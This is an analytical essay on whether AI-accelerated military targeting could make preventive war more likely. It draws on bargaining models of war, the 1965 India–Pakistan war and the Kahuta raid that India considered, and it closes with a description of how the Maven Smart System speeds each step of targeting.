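# Whether AI-accelerated targeting invites preventive war, with India and Pakistan as test cases

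## The claim and its terms

AI-accelerated targeting uses artificial intelligence to speed up the steps from detecting an object to assigning a weapon to it and checking the result. Preventive war is war that a state begins mainly to stop an expected loss of relative power, with no attack imminent. The claim is that faster targeting invites preventive war because a government that can find and strike targets much faster than its rival, or that expects its rival to gain such a lead, may decide it has to fight before the chance passes.

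AI is already speeding up military targeting. On 11 March 2026, eleven days into the US and Israeli war against Iran, Admiral Brad Cooper, the head of US Central Command, said that AI systems "help us sift through vast amounts of data in seconds", according to the Australian Institute of International Affairs' *How AI-enabled Targeting Could Intensify Global Arms Competition*. In Vision of Humanity's *How AI Is Rewriting the Rules of Modern Warfare*, Craig Jones, a specialist in how armed forces select and strike targets, credits the US military's Maven Smart System with much of the increase in speed. Faster targeting could help to cause a war only if several other conditions also hold.

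### What the claim needs

For AI-accelerated targeting to invite preventive war, it must give one side a real advantage in speed, and either that advantage must be about to fade or a rival must be about to gain one. Leaders must notice this and conclude that fighting now is better than fighting later. If the rival has nuclear weapons, the prospect of retaliation must also fail to deter those leaders.

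Any of these can be false while the others are true. If each had a 70 per cent chance of being true, given that the ones before it were true, all five would be true about one time in six. The 70 per cent is only an illustration, since nobody has measured the real figures, but it shows why good evidence about speed, the easiest part to observe, settles little about war.

For AI-accelerated targeting to invite preventive war, the added speed has to bring a worthwhile gain. In his MIT teaching notes, *Military Power and the Causes of War*, Stephen Van Evera points out that small advantages in force matter most when conquest is easy, because an attacker can then turn them into large territorial gains. An army that finds targets ten times faster but cannot take or hold ground gains little from its speed.

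The claim also requires the lead to last for the right length of time. A lead of a few weeks is too brief to plan a war around, and one that never ends sets no deadline. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) reports that some analysts think espionage would make any AI advantage short-lived. Leaders must also be able to see roughly when the lead will end. These conditions are hard to meet, since AI is harder to count than planes or missiles and, as Rendall and colleagues argue, rival governments will probably reach different conclusions about how it affects the balance of power.

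The political scientist Jack Levy (2011), in *Preventive War*, sums up the core of the theory as "better now than later". A declining state fights while it still can because it fears weaker bargaining, growing demands or a worse war in future. As Van Evera's notes spell out, this reasoning assumes that the state thinks a later war is likely. A government that expects lasting peace with a stronger neighbour has no reason to fight today, and one that can find allies or build up its own forces has less reason.

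Nuclear weapons are the hardest obstacle to the claim. A second strike is nuclear retaliation by forces that survive a first attack, and in an interview with 80,000 Hours about AI and deterrence, Sam Winter-Levy and Nikita Lalwani treat the ability to deliver one as the central pillar of nuclear deterrence. An attacker that cannot destroy all of its rival's weapons must expect the rest to hit its own cities. The claim can hold only if leaders think the conflict will stay below the nuclear level, or if they think AI has made counterforce work, meaning attacks on an opponent's nuclear weapons and launchers rather than its cities. *Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) describes the second possibility, in which a state that knows where its opponent's nuclear weapons are can attack preventively with a much lower risk of retaliation. Rendall and colleagues cite the political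 scientist James Fearon, who argues instead that countermeasures could defeat such methods even if a superintelligent machine directed them.

### An 18-month lead

An invented case helps distinguish the terms. Two neighbours, Arland and Belmark, both have missile launchers that move every hour. With new software, Arland's staff can go from a drone's first sighting of a launcher to a strike order in ten minutes. Belmark's staff need four hours, by which time the launcher has moved. Belmark has ordered a similar system, which will enter service in 18 months.

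A window is a limited period in which a state is stronger, or less exposed, relative to a rival than it expects to be later. The 18 months are a window of opportunity for Arland, which holds a temporary advantage that it could use by attacking. The same months are a window of vulnerability for Belmark because it is exposed to that advantage.

Suppose Belmark has no plans to attack anyone, but Arland's cabinet fears that Belmark's larger army will decide any war once both sides have fast software. In month 15, Arland attacks to break up that army. This is preventive war. If the cabinet had instead wanted a disputed province and seen that it would be easy to seize this year, the same attack would be opportunistic, a war for gain. The two cases differ only in the cabinet's motives, and real cabinets usually have several at once. Levy could think of no historical case in which the preventive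 motive alone was enough to produce a war, and he would rather speak of a preventive motive or strategy than of preventive wars as a type.

Suppose instead that in month three, Arland's satellites show Belmark's crews fuelling their missiles. Arland's generals believe an attack will come by morning, so they strike tonight. This is pre-emption, or striking first in the belief that the other side is about to attack. The 18 months play no part in the decision. Levy distinguishes the two by motive, since pre-emptors do not want a war but think they have no choice, whereas preventers want one soon to avoid a worse one later. A preventer may not want to fire the first shot. In 1914, on the account Levy follows, German leaders wanted a war to block Russia's rise but insisted on letting Russia mobilise first so that it would take the blame.

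First-strike advantage is the gain in a state's chance of winning from attacking first rather than being attacked first. It describes the military situation, whatever either side's motives. If Arland would win 70 per cent of the wars it started and 50 per cent of the wars Belmark started, its first-strike advantage is 20 percentage points. If it would win 70 per cent either way, the advantage is zero, but Arland still has its window, because its odds will drop when Belmark's software arrives. Conversely, two states with identical fast systems have no window, yet each may gain a great deal by hitting the other's launchers before those launchers move. A window therefore affects the year in which a state would choose to fight, while a first-strike advantage affects the hour. Van Evera adds that a benefit from moving first tempts both sides, since each can deny it to the other only by taking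 it.

Arland's lead also gives Belmark a reason to attack. A year earlier, Arland is still testing its software. Belmark's intelligence service has found out about the tests, and its government expects 18 months of exposure. Both staffs are still equally slow, so Belmark's odds are better now than they will be once the system works. Belmark may therefore strike before the lead is complete, which would also be a preventive war. After the system enters service, Belmark has lost its best chance, and Arland is the side with a deadline.

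Arland could promise not to use its lead, but Belmark would be unwise to rely on that promise, because nothing would hold Arland to it once the software worked. Theorists call this a commitment problem. It arises when a state cannot bind itself not to exploit its future strength, and it can make war rational for the state's rival. Formal models of preventive war rest on it. *Demonstrating Restraint* (2026), a paper on far more powerful AI, proposes that the leading state take visible steps to raise its rivals' confidence that it will not trample them. Rivals might not need full reassurance, only enough to keep them from choosing war.

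Levy's hypotheses suggest that Arland is more likely to attack than Belmark. He expects permanent shifts in power to provoke preventive action more often than temporary ones, and Belmark's exposure is temporary. Hiding its launchers for 18 months, or finding an ally, may well look better to Belmark than a war. He also observes that weaker states rarely start preventive wars against stronger ones, though Japan's attack on the United States in 1941 is an important exception. A short lead therefore gives the leading state a reason to act soon and the other state a reason to wait. The lagging state has a stronger reason to attack if it expects the leader to attack or blackmail it during the 18 months, or to use that time to extend its lead.

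Most recent writing on AI and preventive war is about AI far more capable than targeting software. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025), in *Superintelligence Strategy*, worry that merely pursuing a decisive AI breakthrough could tempt rivals to act "before their window closes". They recall that the philosopher Bertrand Russell proposed preventive nuclear strikes on the Soviet Union, and that the United States seriously considered crippling China's nuclear programme in the early 1960s. The United States did not attack in either case. Burdette and Demelash (2025), in *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, consider three scenarios involving artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that matches or exceeds people at a broad range of tasks. They judge the probability of war to be low in absolute terms, and think a state is more likely to fight to preserve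 its own monopoly on such AI than to prevent a rival from getting one.

That ranking may carry over to targeting, but the sizes will not. Superintelligence might bring a permanent advantage over everyone, while faster targeting brings an edge in certain kinds of battle, so the motive to fight over it should be weaker. Targeting is still more dangerous in one respect, because nobody can dismiss targeting software as science fiction after the war in Iran. Rendall and colleagues expect policymakers to dismiss superintelligence that way, which lowers the risk of a war to stop it.

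### Windows that leaders only believe in

A perceived window is one that leaders believe in, whether or not it exists, and that belief is enough for a decision to go to war. Suppose that Arland's software performs well in trials but badly in the field, where rain, jamming and decoys ruin its results, so that Arland has no real lead. If Arland's cabinet has seen only the trials, it still attacks in month 15. If Belmark's government has seen only Arland's publicity, it may attack a year earlier.

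Van Evera writes in his notes that windows are "common in perception, rare in reality", and he quotes the German chancellor Otto von Bismarck's description of preventive war as committing suicide from fear of death. His book *Causes of War* makes a similar argument about first-strike advantages and easy conquest. It argues that policymakers often believe these conditions exist when they don't, and it blames such errors for many modern wars. The 2003 invasion of Iraq fits this pattern. American leaders justified it largely by the danger of an Iraqi nuclear capability, but the occupying forces found no working weapons programme.

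Levy reached a compatible view in his 1987 article *Declining Power and the Preventive Motivation for War*. He located the preventive motive in leaders' perceptions that their state is declining relative to a rival, and in their fear of the consequences. Such perceptions can easily be wrong when military technology is new. Horowitz (2026) notes in *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability* that applications of a technology often pass through a life cycle in which their perceived and actual effectiveness differ.

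The claim therefore has two versions that need different evidence. The version about real windows needs proof that AI changes who wins, and for how long, while the version about perceived windows needs proof that leaders believed they had a lead, expected it to end and acted for that reason. Showing that a targeting system is overrated weakens the first version but does not affect the second. However, almost any war can be attributed to some belief afterwards, so to count as evidence for the second version, the belief should appear in what leaders said, ordered or planned before the fighting began.

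### The nuclear rivals of South Asia

A nuclear dyad is a pair of rival states that both have nuclear weapons. India belongs to two, one with Pakistan and one with China. China first tested a nuclear weapon in 1964 and India in 1974. India tested again in May 1998, and Pakistan responded with its first tests later that month. The two dyads are connected because what India buys with China in mind also worries Pakistan.

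India's conventional (non-nuclear) forces are much stronger than Pakistan's. It has the larger army and an economy roughly ten times the size. Pakistan relies on its nuclear weapons to compensate. It has always refused to rule out using them first, and it has built short-range nuclear missiles that it could fire at an advancing Indian army. India has pledged not to use nuclear weapons first, although its 2003 doctrine keeps the option of nuclear retaliation for a major chemical or biological attack. In 2019 its defence minister, Rajnath Singh, said the pledge's future would depend on circumstances.

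Kashmir is the recurring trigger for conflict between India and Pakistan. Both have claimed the Himalayan region since the partition of British India in 1947, and each controls part of it. They fought over it in 1947–48, 1965 and 1999. More recent crises have tended to begin with a militant attack on Indian soldiers or civilians, which India blames on Pakistan and answers with force. The conflict of May 2025 began this way.

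India is more likely than Pakistan to hold any lead in targeting, though it may well lag behind China. Levy's remark about weaker states suggests that Pakistan would seldom choose a preventive war, but he was comparing chances of victory, and Pakistan's policy of possible first use does not depend on winning. Whether Pakistan trusts its nuclear forces to survive an attack matters more. Horowitz argues that states with more confidence in their second-strike forces are less likely to take dangerous risks with AI in the nuclear field.

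Much of the public worry about AI in South Asia concerns shorter decision time rather than preventive war. Decision time is how long leaders have to judge a warning or an attack before they must respond. *India and Pakistan risk an AI-enabled nuclear catastrophe*, an opinion article in Asia Times (2026), describes speed in the region as a "risk multiplier" because it leaves less time to prevent escalation. Short decision time can turn a border crisis into a nuclear one even when neither government wanted a war or considered who would be stronger in two years. In a preventive war, a government does consider its future strength and chooses when to attack on that basis.

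## Why a state might fight now to avoid being weaker later

War destroys part of what the two sides are fighting over, so two governments that could both foresee the result would do better to agree on a settlement that matched it. Fearon showed in *Rationalist explanations for war* (1995) that such settlements exist under very broad conditions. The puzzle is why leaders fail to find them or refuse to sign them.

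The political scientist Robert Powell states the argument mathematically in *War as a Commitment Problem* (2006). Two states, A and B, dispute a territory worth 1. If they fight, A wins all of it with probability p, B wins all of it otherwise, and the fighting destroys a share d of its value. War is therefore worth p(1−d) to A and (1−p)(1−d) to B. If p is 0.6 and d is 0.2, A can expect 0.48 from fighting and B can expect 0.32. Peace would save the other 0.2, so any peaceful division that gives A between 0.48 and 0.68 leaves both sides better off than war would. Theorists call this interval the bargaining range.

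Fearon finds essentially two reasons why rational leaders might fight anyway. One is private information. A state knows more about its own strength and resolve than its rival does, and it gains by exaggerating them. If A is strong and B doubts it, B may offer 0.4 when A needs 0.48. A cannot convince B by announcing its strength, because a weak A would announce the same thing.

The other reason is the commitment problem, which can block a settlement that suits both sides even when each fully understands the other. Powell thinks scholars have relied too heavily on private information to explain war. That explanation implies that a state that fully understood its enemy would always settle with it, but in 1939 British ministers became less willing to settle with Hitler as they grew surer of what he wanted.

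Some scholars add that some things, such as holy places, cannot be divided, and people often describe Kashmir this way. Powell argues that indivisibility does not explain war either. A state with a 60 percent chance of winning a territory by fighting could instead accept a lottery with the same odds, and both sides would avoid the losses of war. The lottery fails because the loser would still have an army and no reason to hand over the territory.

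### How large the shift has to be

Commitment problems become dangerous when power is shifting. In the earlier example, the invented neighbours Arland and Belmark will have equally fast targeting software in 18 months. Suppose Arland would win 70 per cent of wars fought today and 50 per cent of wars fought after Belmark's software arrives, and that any war destroys a tenth of the stakes.

If Arland attacks today, it can expect 0.7 × 0.9 = 0.63 of the stakes in this and every later period, because the winner in Powell's model keeps the prize for good. If Arland waits, Belmark will be able to expect 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.45 from a war and will accept no settlement worth less, so Arland can keep at most 0.55. To prevent the attack, Belmark can offer Arland everything in dispute for the next 18 months and promise to leave it 0.63 after that. But Arland has no reason to believe the promise, since Belmark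 would by then gain from breaking it. If Arland is patient, meaning that it cares about later periods almost as much as the present one, 18 months of concessions matter less to it than the lasting difference between 0.63 and 0.55, so it attacks.

If war would instead destroy a fifth of the stakes, Arland would do better to wait. Attacking now would be worth 0.56 to Arland, while waiting would leave it 0.60, because Belmark could later insist on 0.40.

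Δ is the expected rise in the rival's chance of winning, here 0.2. A patient declining state prefers war when Δ(1−d) is greater than d. The left side is how much more the rival could gain by fighting once it is stronger. The right side is what war destroys. Peace saves that amount, and the rival has to draw on it to compensate the declining state for not fighting. The rival's present chance of winning cancels out, so the threshold is the same whether the declining state expects to win or lose a war today.

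| Share of the stakes that war destroys (d) | Rise in the rival's chance of winning that makes war attractive (Δ) |
|---|---|
| 0.05 | more than about 0.05 |
| 0.1 | more than about 0.11 |
| 0.2 | more than 0.25 |
| 0.3 | more than about 0.43 |
| 0.4 | more than about 0.67 |
| 0.5 or above | no rise is enough |

The required shift grows faster than d, the share of the stakes that war would destroy. At d = 0.5, Belmark's chance of winning would have to rise by more than 100 percentage points, which is impossible. Belmark starts with a 30 per cent chance and can gain at most 70 points, so Arland has no preventive motive if war would destroy more than about 41 per cent of the stakes.

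Arland has less reason to attack if it cares less about the future. If war destroys a tenth of the stakes, Arland attacks only if it values the next 18 months at more than about 82 per cent of the present 18. A slower shift in power also makes peace easier to keep. Suppose Arland values each 18-month period at 85 per cent of the one before. If Belmark's software arrives all at once, the best possible peace is worth about 0.62 to Arland, just under the 0.63 it can get by fighting, so it attacks. If the software arrives in two halves, 18 months apart, Belmark has two periods instead of one in which to make concessions. Peace is then worth up to about 0.67, and Arland does not attack. Powell therefore stresses shifts that are both large and rapid. He explains pre-emption in the same way, since a state that keeps negotiating gives its rival the chance to strike first.

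Powell also describes a motive for war that requires no shift in either side's chance of winning. A state may be able to deter its rival indefinitely, but only by spending heavily every year. If that spending exceeds the expected cost of a war that would remove the threat, fighting can look cheaper. Powell cites a 1953 letter from President Eisenhower to his secretary of state, John Foster Dulles. Eisenhower feared that the price of permanent readiness would drive the United States either to war or to some form of dictatorship. He wondered whether duty to future generations might require starting a war "at the most propitious moment", though he never started one. An endless race in sensors, drones and software could put similar pressure on a poorer state.

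### What nuclear weapons do to the calculation

Nobody knows in advance what share of the stakes, d, a war between nuclear powers would destroy, because the war may not stay conventional. Suppose that a conventional war between Arland and Belmark would destroy a tenth of the stakes and a nuclear war would destroy everything. If Arland puts the chance of nuclear war at one in 20, its expected d is 0.145, and the 20-point shift still narrowly justifies an attack. If it puts the chance at one in ten, expected d rises to 0.19 and the attack is no longer justified. The threshold is about 7 per cent for a 20-point shift and about 26 per cent for a 50-point shift.

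The figures are invented, but they illustrate how a modest risk of nuclear war cancels the motive that a moderate lead in targeting could create. Nuclear weapons also make the shift in power itself smaller. A war in Powell's model ends with one state eliminated, whereas neither state in a nuclear dyad can eliminate a rival capable of a second strike without suffering ruinous retaliation. Faster targeting may change who wins a battle for a valley but have little effect on which states survive.

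However, leaders have to guess d. A government that is sure it can keep a war short and local, or that believes it can destroy the other side's nuclear weapons before anyone fires them, will again put it at a tenth. AI could therefore make war more likely by leading governments to expect small losses, even if it hardly alters the future balance of power. The stakes also matter, because d is a share of what the two sides are fighting over, not of national wealth. Losing fifty aircraft means a much higher d in a war over a single ridge than in a war for national survival.

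### Where the model is too simple

Powell assumes that the winner loses the same share of the prize whichever side wins. If the shares differ, the answer can change. Suppose Arland expects that it would lose 5 per cent of the prize in winning, while Belmark would lose 30 per cent. Attacking now is worth 0.665 to Arland. If Arland waits, Belmark could later insist on 0.35, leaving Arland 0.65, so Arland attacks. If each side expected to lose 17.5 per cent, the average of the two, Arland would wait. Enthusiasts for fast targeting promise this kind of lopsided war, in which the side with the better system loses little.

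The model also holds d constant over time, but a rival about to acquire nuclear weapons will be much more damaging to fight next year than this year. The last months before its first bomb are therefore more dangerous than the inequality implies.

The model's least realistic assumption for AI is complete information, meaning that both states know their odds of winning now, their odds later, and when those odds will change. Alexandre Debs and Nuno Monteiro argue in *Known Unknowns* (2014) that most large and sudden shifts in power come from a government's own decision to arm. If the rival could see that decision, it would threaten war, and the arming state would drop the programme without a fight. War becomes possible when the programme is hard to see. One government may risk trying to finish in secret, and the other may attack on suspicion and sometimes be wrong. Their main case is the American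 invasion of Iraq in 2003.

Targeting software could raise the risk of preventive war because little of it is visible from a satellite, so a rival can suspect far more progress than has been made. But a threat of preventive war deters only if the expected shift in power is big enough to make war worthwhile. Few governments would threaten war over a software upgrade, so an army can upgrade without much fear of attack.

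### What strengthens or weakens the motive

Levy lists conditions under which the preventive motive should be strong, and most of them correspond to a term in the model. Larger shifts in power should be more dangerous than smaller ones, and a complete reversal of rank more dangerous than a partial one. Faster shifts should also be more dangerous, partly because leaders take speed as a sign of how far the shift will go, and partly because they have less time to arm, find allies or negotiate a settlement. The motive should be stronger, too, when leaders expect the shift to last. In the mid-1930s British leaders expected Germany's gain in strength to be temporary, and Levy considers that expectation critical to their choice of appeasement.

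A limited shift in power is most likely to provoke an attack if it takes the rival across a threshold. Levy's clearest example is the nuclear threshold, which motivated Israel's strikes on an Iraqi reactor in 1981 and a Syrian facility in 2007. Japan fought Russia in 1904 partly because of a non-nuclear threshold, the completion of the Trans-Siberian Railway, which would let Russia move far more troops to East Asia. Faster targeting has no equally obvious threshold, because it improves gradually and outsiders would struggle to tell when it became decisive. A system that could suddenly find a rival's mobile missiles might be an exception.

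A state has a stronger motive for preventive war when it expects future hostility and has few alternatives to fighting. Levy illustrates this with Israel after Czechoslovakia agreed to sell arms to Egypt in 1955. Israeli leaders thought another war with Egypt was inevitable, and they had failed to obtain arms from France or the United States. Each of these conditions made immediate war look better to them.

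The losses a state expects from fighting now are a reason to hold back, and they depend on its odds of winning and on what other countries will do. For a limited strike against a weapons programme, Levy also considers how the target would respond and how soon it could rebuild. If the target could recover within a few years, the benefit might be too brief to justify the risk.

Levy is less certain about how leaders respond to decline. A politician who starts a war faces the consequences while in office, but the consequences of waiting fall on a successor, so politicians ought to prefer delay. Yet psychologists find that people take bigger risks to avoid a loss than to make a gain, and a state in decline is facing a loss, which could make its leaders more willing to fight. Levy does not claim to know which tendency is usually stronger.

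Two of the aggravating conditions, an unresolved dispute and an expectation of hostility, are always present between India and Pakistan, so neither can explain why the two countries fight in one year and not in another. Changes in the balance of power might explain it, as might changes in how much leaders expect to lose in a war.

### Do states jump through windows?

Van Evera makes the most thorough case that windows cause war in *Causes of War*, where he argues that nine major wars since 1756 arguably stemmed from windows or from false perceptions of them. He thinks windows are dangerous well beyond the risk of deliberate preventive attack. Declining states take bigger diplomatic risks because an unwanted war now seems less bad to them. They also rush negotiations and put little value on agreements. Rising states hide their grievances to avoid provoking an attack, which makes those grievances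 harder to settle.

Van Evera's most vivid case is Japan in 1941. Japan had a naval advantage in the Pacific that American shipbuilding would soon end. In July the United States cut off Japan's oil, leaving it with reserves for two years at most. On 3 September the chief of Japan's naval staff told his colleagues that Japan could win now but was growing weaker. At a meeting on 30 October two members of the cabinet asked for one more day to think, and Prime Minister Tojo insisted on a decision within two days. Van Evera finds little sign that the leaders at these conferences ever seriously studied Japan's chances against Britain and the United States, whose industrial power was about ten times Japan's.

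The United States had a window of military advantage in the early 1950s. American defence spending rose from $13.1 billion in 1950 to $46.6 billion in 1954, and for a few years the country was far stronger than the Soviet Union. Its planned response to an attack on Berlin hardened from a mild one in 1950–51 to general war from 1952. Van Evera explains that American leaders did not start a war because they expected their superiority to fade into parity rather than weakness, thought a war would be very costly and knew their allies would disapprove. He concludes that under such conditions windows "can bring states to risk war, but not to start it".

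Van Evera has good evidence of how leaders think once they see a window, since he can quote them, but weaker evidence of how often windows lead to war. He picked Germany and Japan partly because their windows, real or imagined, were very large. He doesn't directly test whether wars cluster where windows are largest, saying the data would take a massive effort to collect. Without that test, nobody knows how many windows closed while governments did nothing.

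The political scientist Richard Ned Lebow took up this question in *Windows of Opportunity: Do States Jump Through Them?* (1984). His recent work casts doubt on whether leaders make the necessary calculation at all. *Why Nations Still Fight* (2025) examines every significant use of force between states since 1945. Weaker parties started a significant share of the wars. In many cases Lebow found no evidence that the initiator had tried to assess the balance of power, and he found serious miscalculation in nearly three-quarters of them. His earlier data, going back to 1648, show that initiators won only about half their wars and achieved their political goals in about a quarter.

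If Lebow is right, few cabinets make the calculation that Powell's inequality describes. That would weaken a theory in which governments respond accurately to real windows of opportunity. It would do less damage to a theory based on perceived windows, because a leader can be convinced that time is short without making that calculation.

When fear of decline does lead to war, the war tends to be unusually long and deadly. Weisiger (2013) argues in *Logics of War* that commitment problems produce such wars, and finds that the tenth of wars that are both long and intense account for 86 per cent of battle deaths over the past two centuries. A state fighting to prevent its own decline still has its original reason to fight until it wins decisively. Its fear of the rival is often mistaken, and a rival attacked for plans it never had may conclude that the attacker is simply aggressive and refuse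 to make peace with its government. The low d that makes a preventive war look attractive is therefore likely to be an underestimate.

### Pakistan in 1965

In 1965 Pakistan's leaders believed that time was running out in Kashmir. India had begun to rearm after losing a border war with China in 1962. *Time Pressure and War Initiation* (Paul, 1995) describes a five-year Indian programme to build an army of 825,000 in 21 divisions, an air force of 45 squadrons and new arms factories. The programme was halfway through in 1965. Pakistan had a temporary edge in quality because it had received American Patton tanks and Starfighter jets, while the Indian air force was still absorbing its new Soviet MiG-21s.

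The Quint's *How the Global Dominoes Fell Leading to 1965 India-Pakistan War* dates the steps that followed, beginning with a Pakistani incursion on 24 April into the Rann of Kutch, a salt marsh on the border. On 5 August Pakistan began Operation Gibraltar, sending infiltrators into Indian-held Kashmir to start a rebellion. Operation Grand Slam, an armoured attack, followed on 1 September. On 6 September India surprised Pakistan by attacking across the international border towards Lahore. A ceasefire took effect on 23 September. IDSA's *The Context of the Cease-Fire Decision in the 1965 India-Pakistan War* notes a common view in India that the country stopped fighting too soon and gave up a decisive victory.

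The case that Pakistan had a limited window for war rests on what its leaders thought. Paul quotes the foreign minister, Zulfikar Ali Bhutto, as saying that once India's unfinished arms factories were completed, "India would have been too strong to be beaten". The quotation comes from a magazine article published in 1983, and Bhutto was looking back, so it is weak evidence of what he believed before the fighting. Chaudhuri (2019) gives better evidence in *‘Just Another Border Incident’*, where he lists four assumptions behind the strategy that Bhutto and President Ayub Khan devised. One was that a military solution in Kashmir was "time bound", because Indian arms imports would rule it out by the end of the 1960s.

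The other three assumptions concerned how damaging a war would be. Ayub and Bhutto thought that Kashmir was ready to rebel, that India did not want to fight after its defeat by China, and that Britain and the United States would keep any Indian retaliation limited. Chaudhuri judges that Ayub was wrong about all four. In the model's terms, Pakistan's leaders expected a small d, and the Indian attack towards Lahore showed how badly they had misjudged it. A closing window helps to explain why they acted in 1965 and not later, but they thought they could act at all because they expected a local war that would do little damage.

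The 1962 crisis supports that reading. India was losing to China and was more exposed than it would be in 1965, but Ayub did not attack. Paul attributes his restraint to strong opposition from President Kennedy. Pakistan arguably had a better opportunity in 1962, when the political consequences of attacking were plain, but it went to war in 1965, after its leaders had convinced themselves that those consequences would be small.

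Whether the 1965 war counts as preventive depends on the definition. Pakistan attacked mainly to take Kashmir before a shift in power made that impossible. It was not mainly trying to prevent the shift, since seizing Kashmir would not have stopped India from building arms factories. The war fits Powell's model, in which a state fights to lock in a share of the stakes while it still can. It fits poorly with Levy's definition, which requires an attempt to forestall the shift. Even so, it is an awkward case for Levy's observation that weaker states seldom start wars of this kind. Paul's explanation is that a weaker state may feel more time pressure than a strong one if it has a short-lived advantage in some weapon and thinks it can confine the war to a small area.

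Domestic politics also played a part. An article from USI of India, a defence think tank in Delhi, says that Ayub's popularity was waning after a January 1965 election that it calls rigged, and that war was a way to unite the country. It also mentions a feeling in Pakistan that the army had to strike before India modernised. Powell's version of the commitment problem covers such cases. A leader may prefer war to a settlement that would leave the country richer if winning would improve his chance of keeping office, because nobody can promise him his share once he has lost power. The temptation grows with the chance of victory and the value of holding office. Ayub had both political and military reasons to hurry, and the historical record does not show how much each mattered.

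### The raid on Kahuta that never came

In the second half of the 1970s Pakistan began to build a plant at Kahuta, near Islamabad, to enrich uranium for nuclear weapons. India had tested a nuclear device in 1974 but had not built an arsenal. After Israel bombed the Iraqi reactor in June 1981, Indian officers studied whether they could bomb Kahuta. The press reported in late 1982 that the prime minister, Indira Gandhi, had considered a raid and decided against it. Fears of an Indian strike returned in 1984, and again in the winter of 1986–87, when India held a huge military exercise called Brasstacks near the Pakistani border.

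By most of Levy's conditions, India had a stronger motive than Pakistan had in 1965. The shift in power would be permanent and would make Pakistan a nuclear state. A Pakistani bomb would offset India's advantage in conventional forces and make every later war more dangerous. The target was a single known site. India still did not attack, so the size of an expected shift does not by itself determine whether a state fights.

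A raid on Kahuta would have been more dangerous for India than the raid on Iraq's reactor had been for Israel. Pakistan had strengthened the plant's defences after the Israeli raid and was receiving F-16 fighters from the United States, which needed its help against the Soviet army in Afghanistan. Pakistani officials indicated that they would respond by bombing Indian nuclear sites. One of the most important, at Trombay, lies on the edge of Bombay, so a successful strike there could have spread radioactive material over one of India's largest cities. Iraq had been unable to retaliate against Israel in any comparable way. A raid on Kahuta was therefore likely to begin a full war, and Pakistan might still have rebuilt the plant within a few years.

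India also had the alternative of building its own nuclear weapons, which it had already shown it knew how to do. Like the United States in the early 1950s, it faced a future of stalemate rather than defeat. Pakistan's leaders in 1965 saw no comparable way to keep the military option in Kashmir open, because they could not match India's industry.

The clearest difference between the two decisions was how much harm leaders expected to suffer in return. Ayub and Bhutto assumed that India's reply would be limited, while Indian leaders in the 1980s had good reason to assume that Pakistan's would not be. Pakistan also wanted to change the territorial status quo, while India was largely content with it. Ayub was a former army chief with a shaky hold on power, whereas Indira Gandhi had won an election in 1980. Two cases are not enough to establish how much each of these differences mattered, but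 they are evidence against the idea that a large coming shift is enough to cause a war.

In December 1985 India's prime minister, Rajiv Gandhi, and Pakistan's president, Zia ul-Haq, agreed that neither country would attack the other's nuclear installations. The two governments signed a formal agreement three years later. Such a promise would ordinarily run into the commitment problem, but each side had a reason to keep this one because the other could punish a breach by attacking its reactors. By the time they signed, foreign governments widely believed that Pakistan could assemble a bomb, so an Indian cabinet reconsidering a raid on Pakistan's installations would have had to allow for a nuclear reply.

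## What AI speeds up in targeting, and how long a lead lasts

A lead in targeting gives a state a reason to fight early only if the lead would change who wins and the rival is likely to catch up within a few years. Most of the public evidence concerns the Maven Smart System, which American forces used against Iran in 2026.

The Pentagon founded Project Maven in 2017 to find objects of interest in drone video. Google worked on it at first but withdrew in 2018 after employees protested. Palantir, which makes software for combining data, became the main contractor and built the Maven Smart System, which combines intelligence, maps and strike planning on one screen. By September 2026 more than 100,000 people were using it, up from about 50,000 in January, as Harper reported in *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System* (2026).

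### The targeting cycle

Targeting has eight steps. Staffs detect an object, identify it, locate it, rank it against other targets, match it to a weapon, approve the strike, carry it out and assess the damage.

AI first made a large difference in detection, because sensors collect far more than people can look at. *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, an explainer from the Washington think tank CSIS, cites a 2022 estimate by the chief technology officer of Maxar, a satellite company, that one analyst would need 85 years to review a single day of the company's images. Maven's computer-vision models, which recognise objects in pictures, scan satellite images and drone video and put a yellow box around each possible target. In 2024 the system at US Central Command, which runs American operations in the Middle East, drew on 179 data sources. Drew Cukor, the retired Marine colonel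 who first led Project Maven, said staffs used to spend 97 per cent of their time gathering data and 3 per cent analysing it.

Identification is harder. An object may fill only three pixels of an image, as the Bloomberg reporter Katrina Manson explains in *The AI War on Iran*, a Democracy Now! interview. In one early case, Microsoft gave up on finer categories and sorted everything into people and vehicles, which did not help distinguish a fighter from a child. *Deadly Iran school strike casts shadow over Pentagon's AI targeting push* (Livingstone, 2026) cites 2024 Pentagon data showing that Maven identified objects correctly about 60 per cent of the time, compared with 84 per cent for human analysts, and less than 30 per cent of the time in bad weather or poor visibility. The system has improved since then, but analysts still have to confirm its labels.

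Staffs need target coordinates that are precise enough for a weapon and still correct when the weapon lands. Maven plots each object on a shared map with its position and elevation. Manson describes a case in Ukraine where American analysts passed on the position of what they took to be a Russian mobile missile launcher, and Ukrainian forces hit it 18 minutes later.

Large language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots, help mainly with ranking. Palantir added Anthropic's model Claude to Maven in late 2024. Klare (2026) reports in *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* that commanders can ask for a list of targets, such as radar stations or missile batteries, and have the system rank them by importance. The models also summarise intelligence reports and draft possible courses of action. An anonymous official at the US agency that analyses satellite imagery told Manson that language models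 make targeting five times faster, on top of a tenfold gain from computer vision. CSIS repeats the estimate but cites no test of it.

To match a target to a weapon, the software compares the available aircraft and missiles by distance, fuel and time to strike, and recommends one. Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, says staffs used to move this information by hand between eight or nine systems. In US Army exercises, passing a target along took less than a minute by 2024, according to C4ISRNET, a defence technology news site.

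People make the decision to strike. Admiral Cooper of Central Command said that humans "will always make final decisions on what to shoot", as quoted in DefenseScoop's *Centcom commander touts use of AI in fight against Iran*. Maven sends the request up the chain of command and records the answer. A person may still approve a strike with little thought. The degree of human oversight in Iran remains unclear, according to *Defence AI Beyond the Headlines*, a commentary from the British defence think tank RUSI.

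After the strike, analysts report the damage. Maven can process those reports and produce a new target list within minutes.

### Where the speed figures come from

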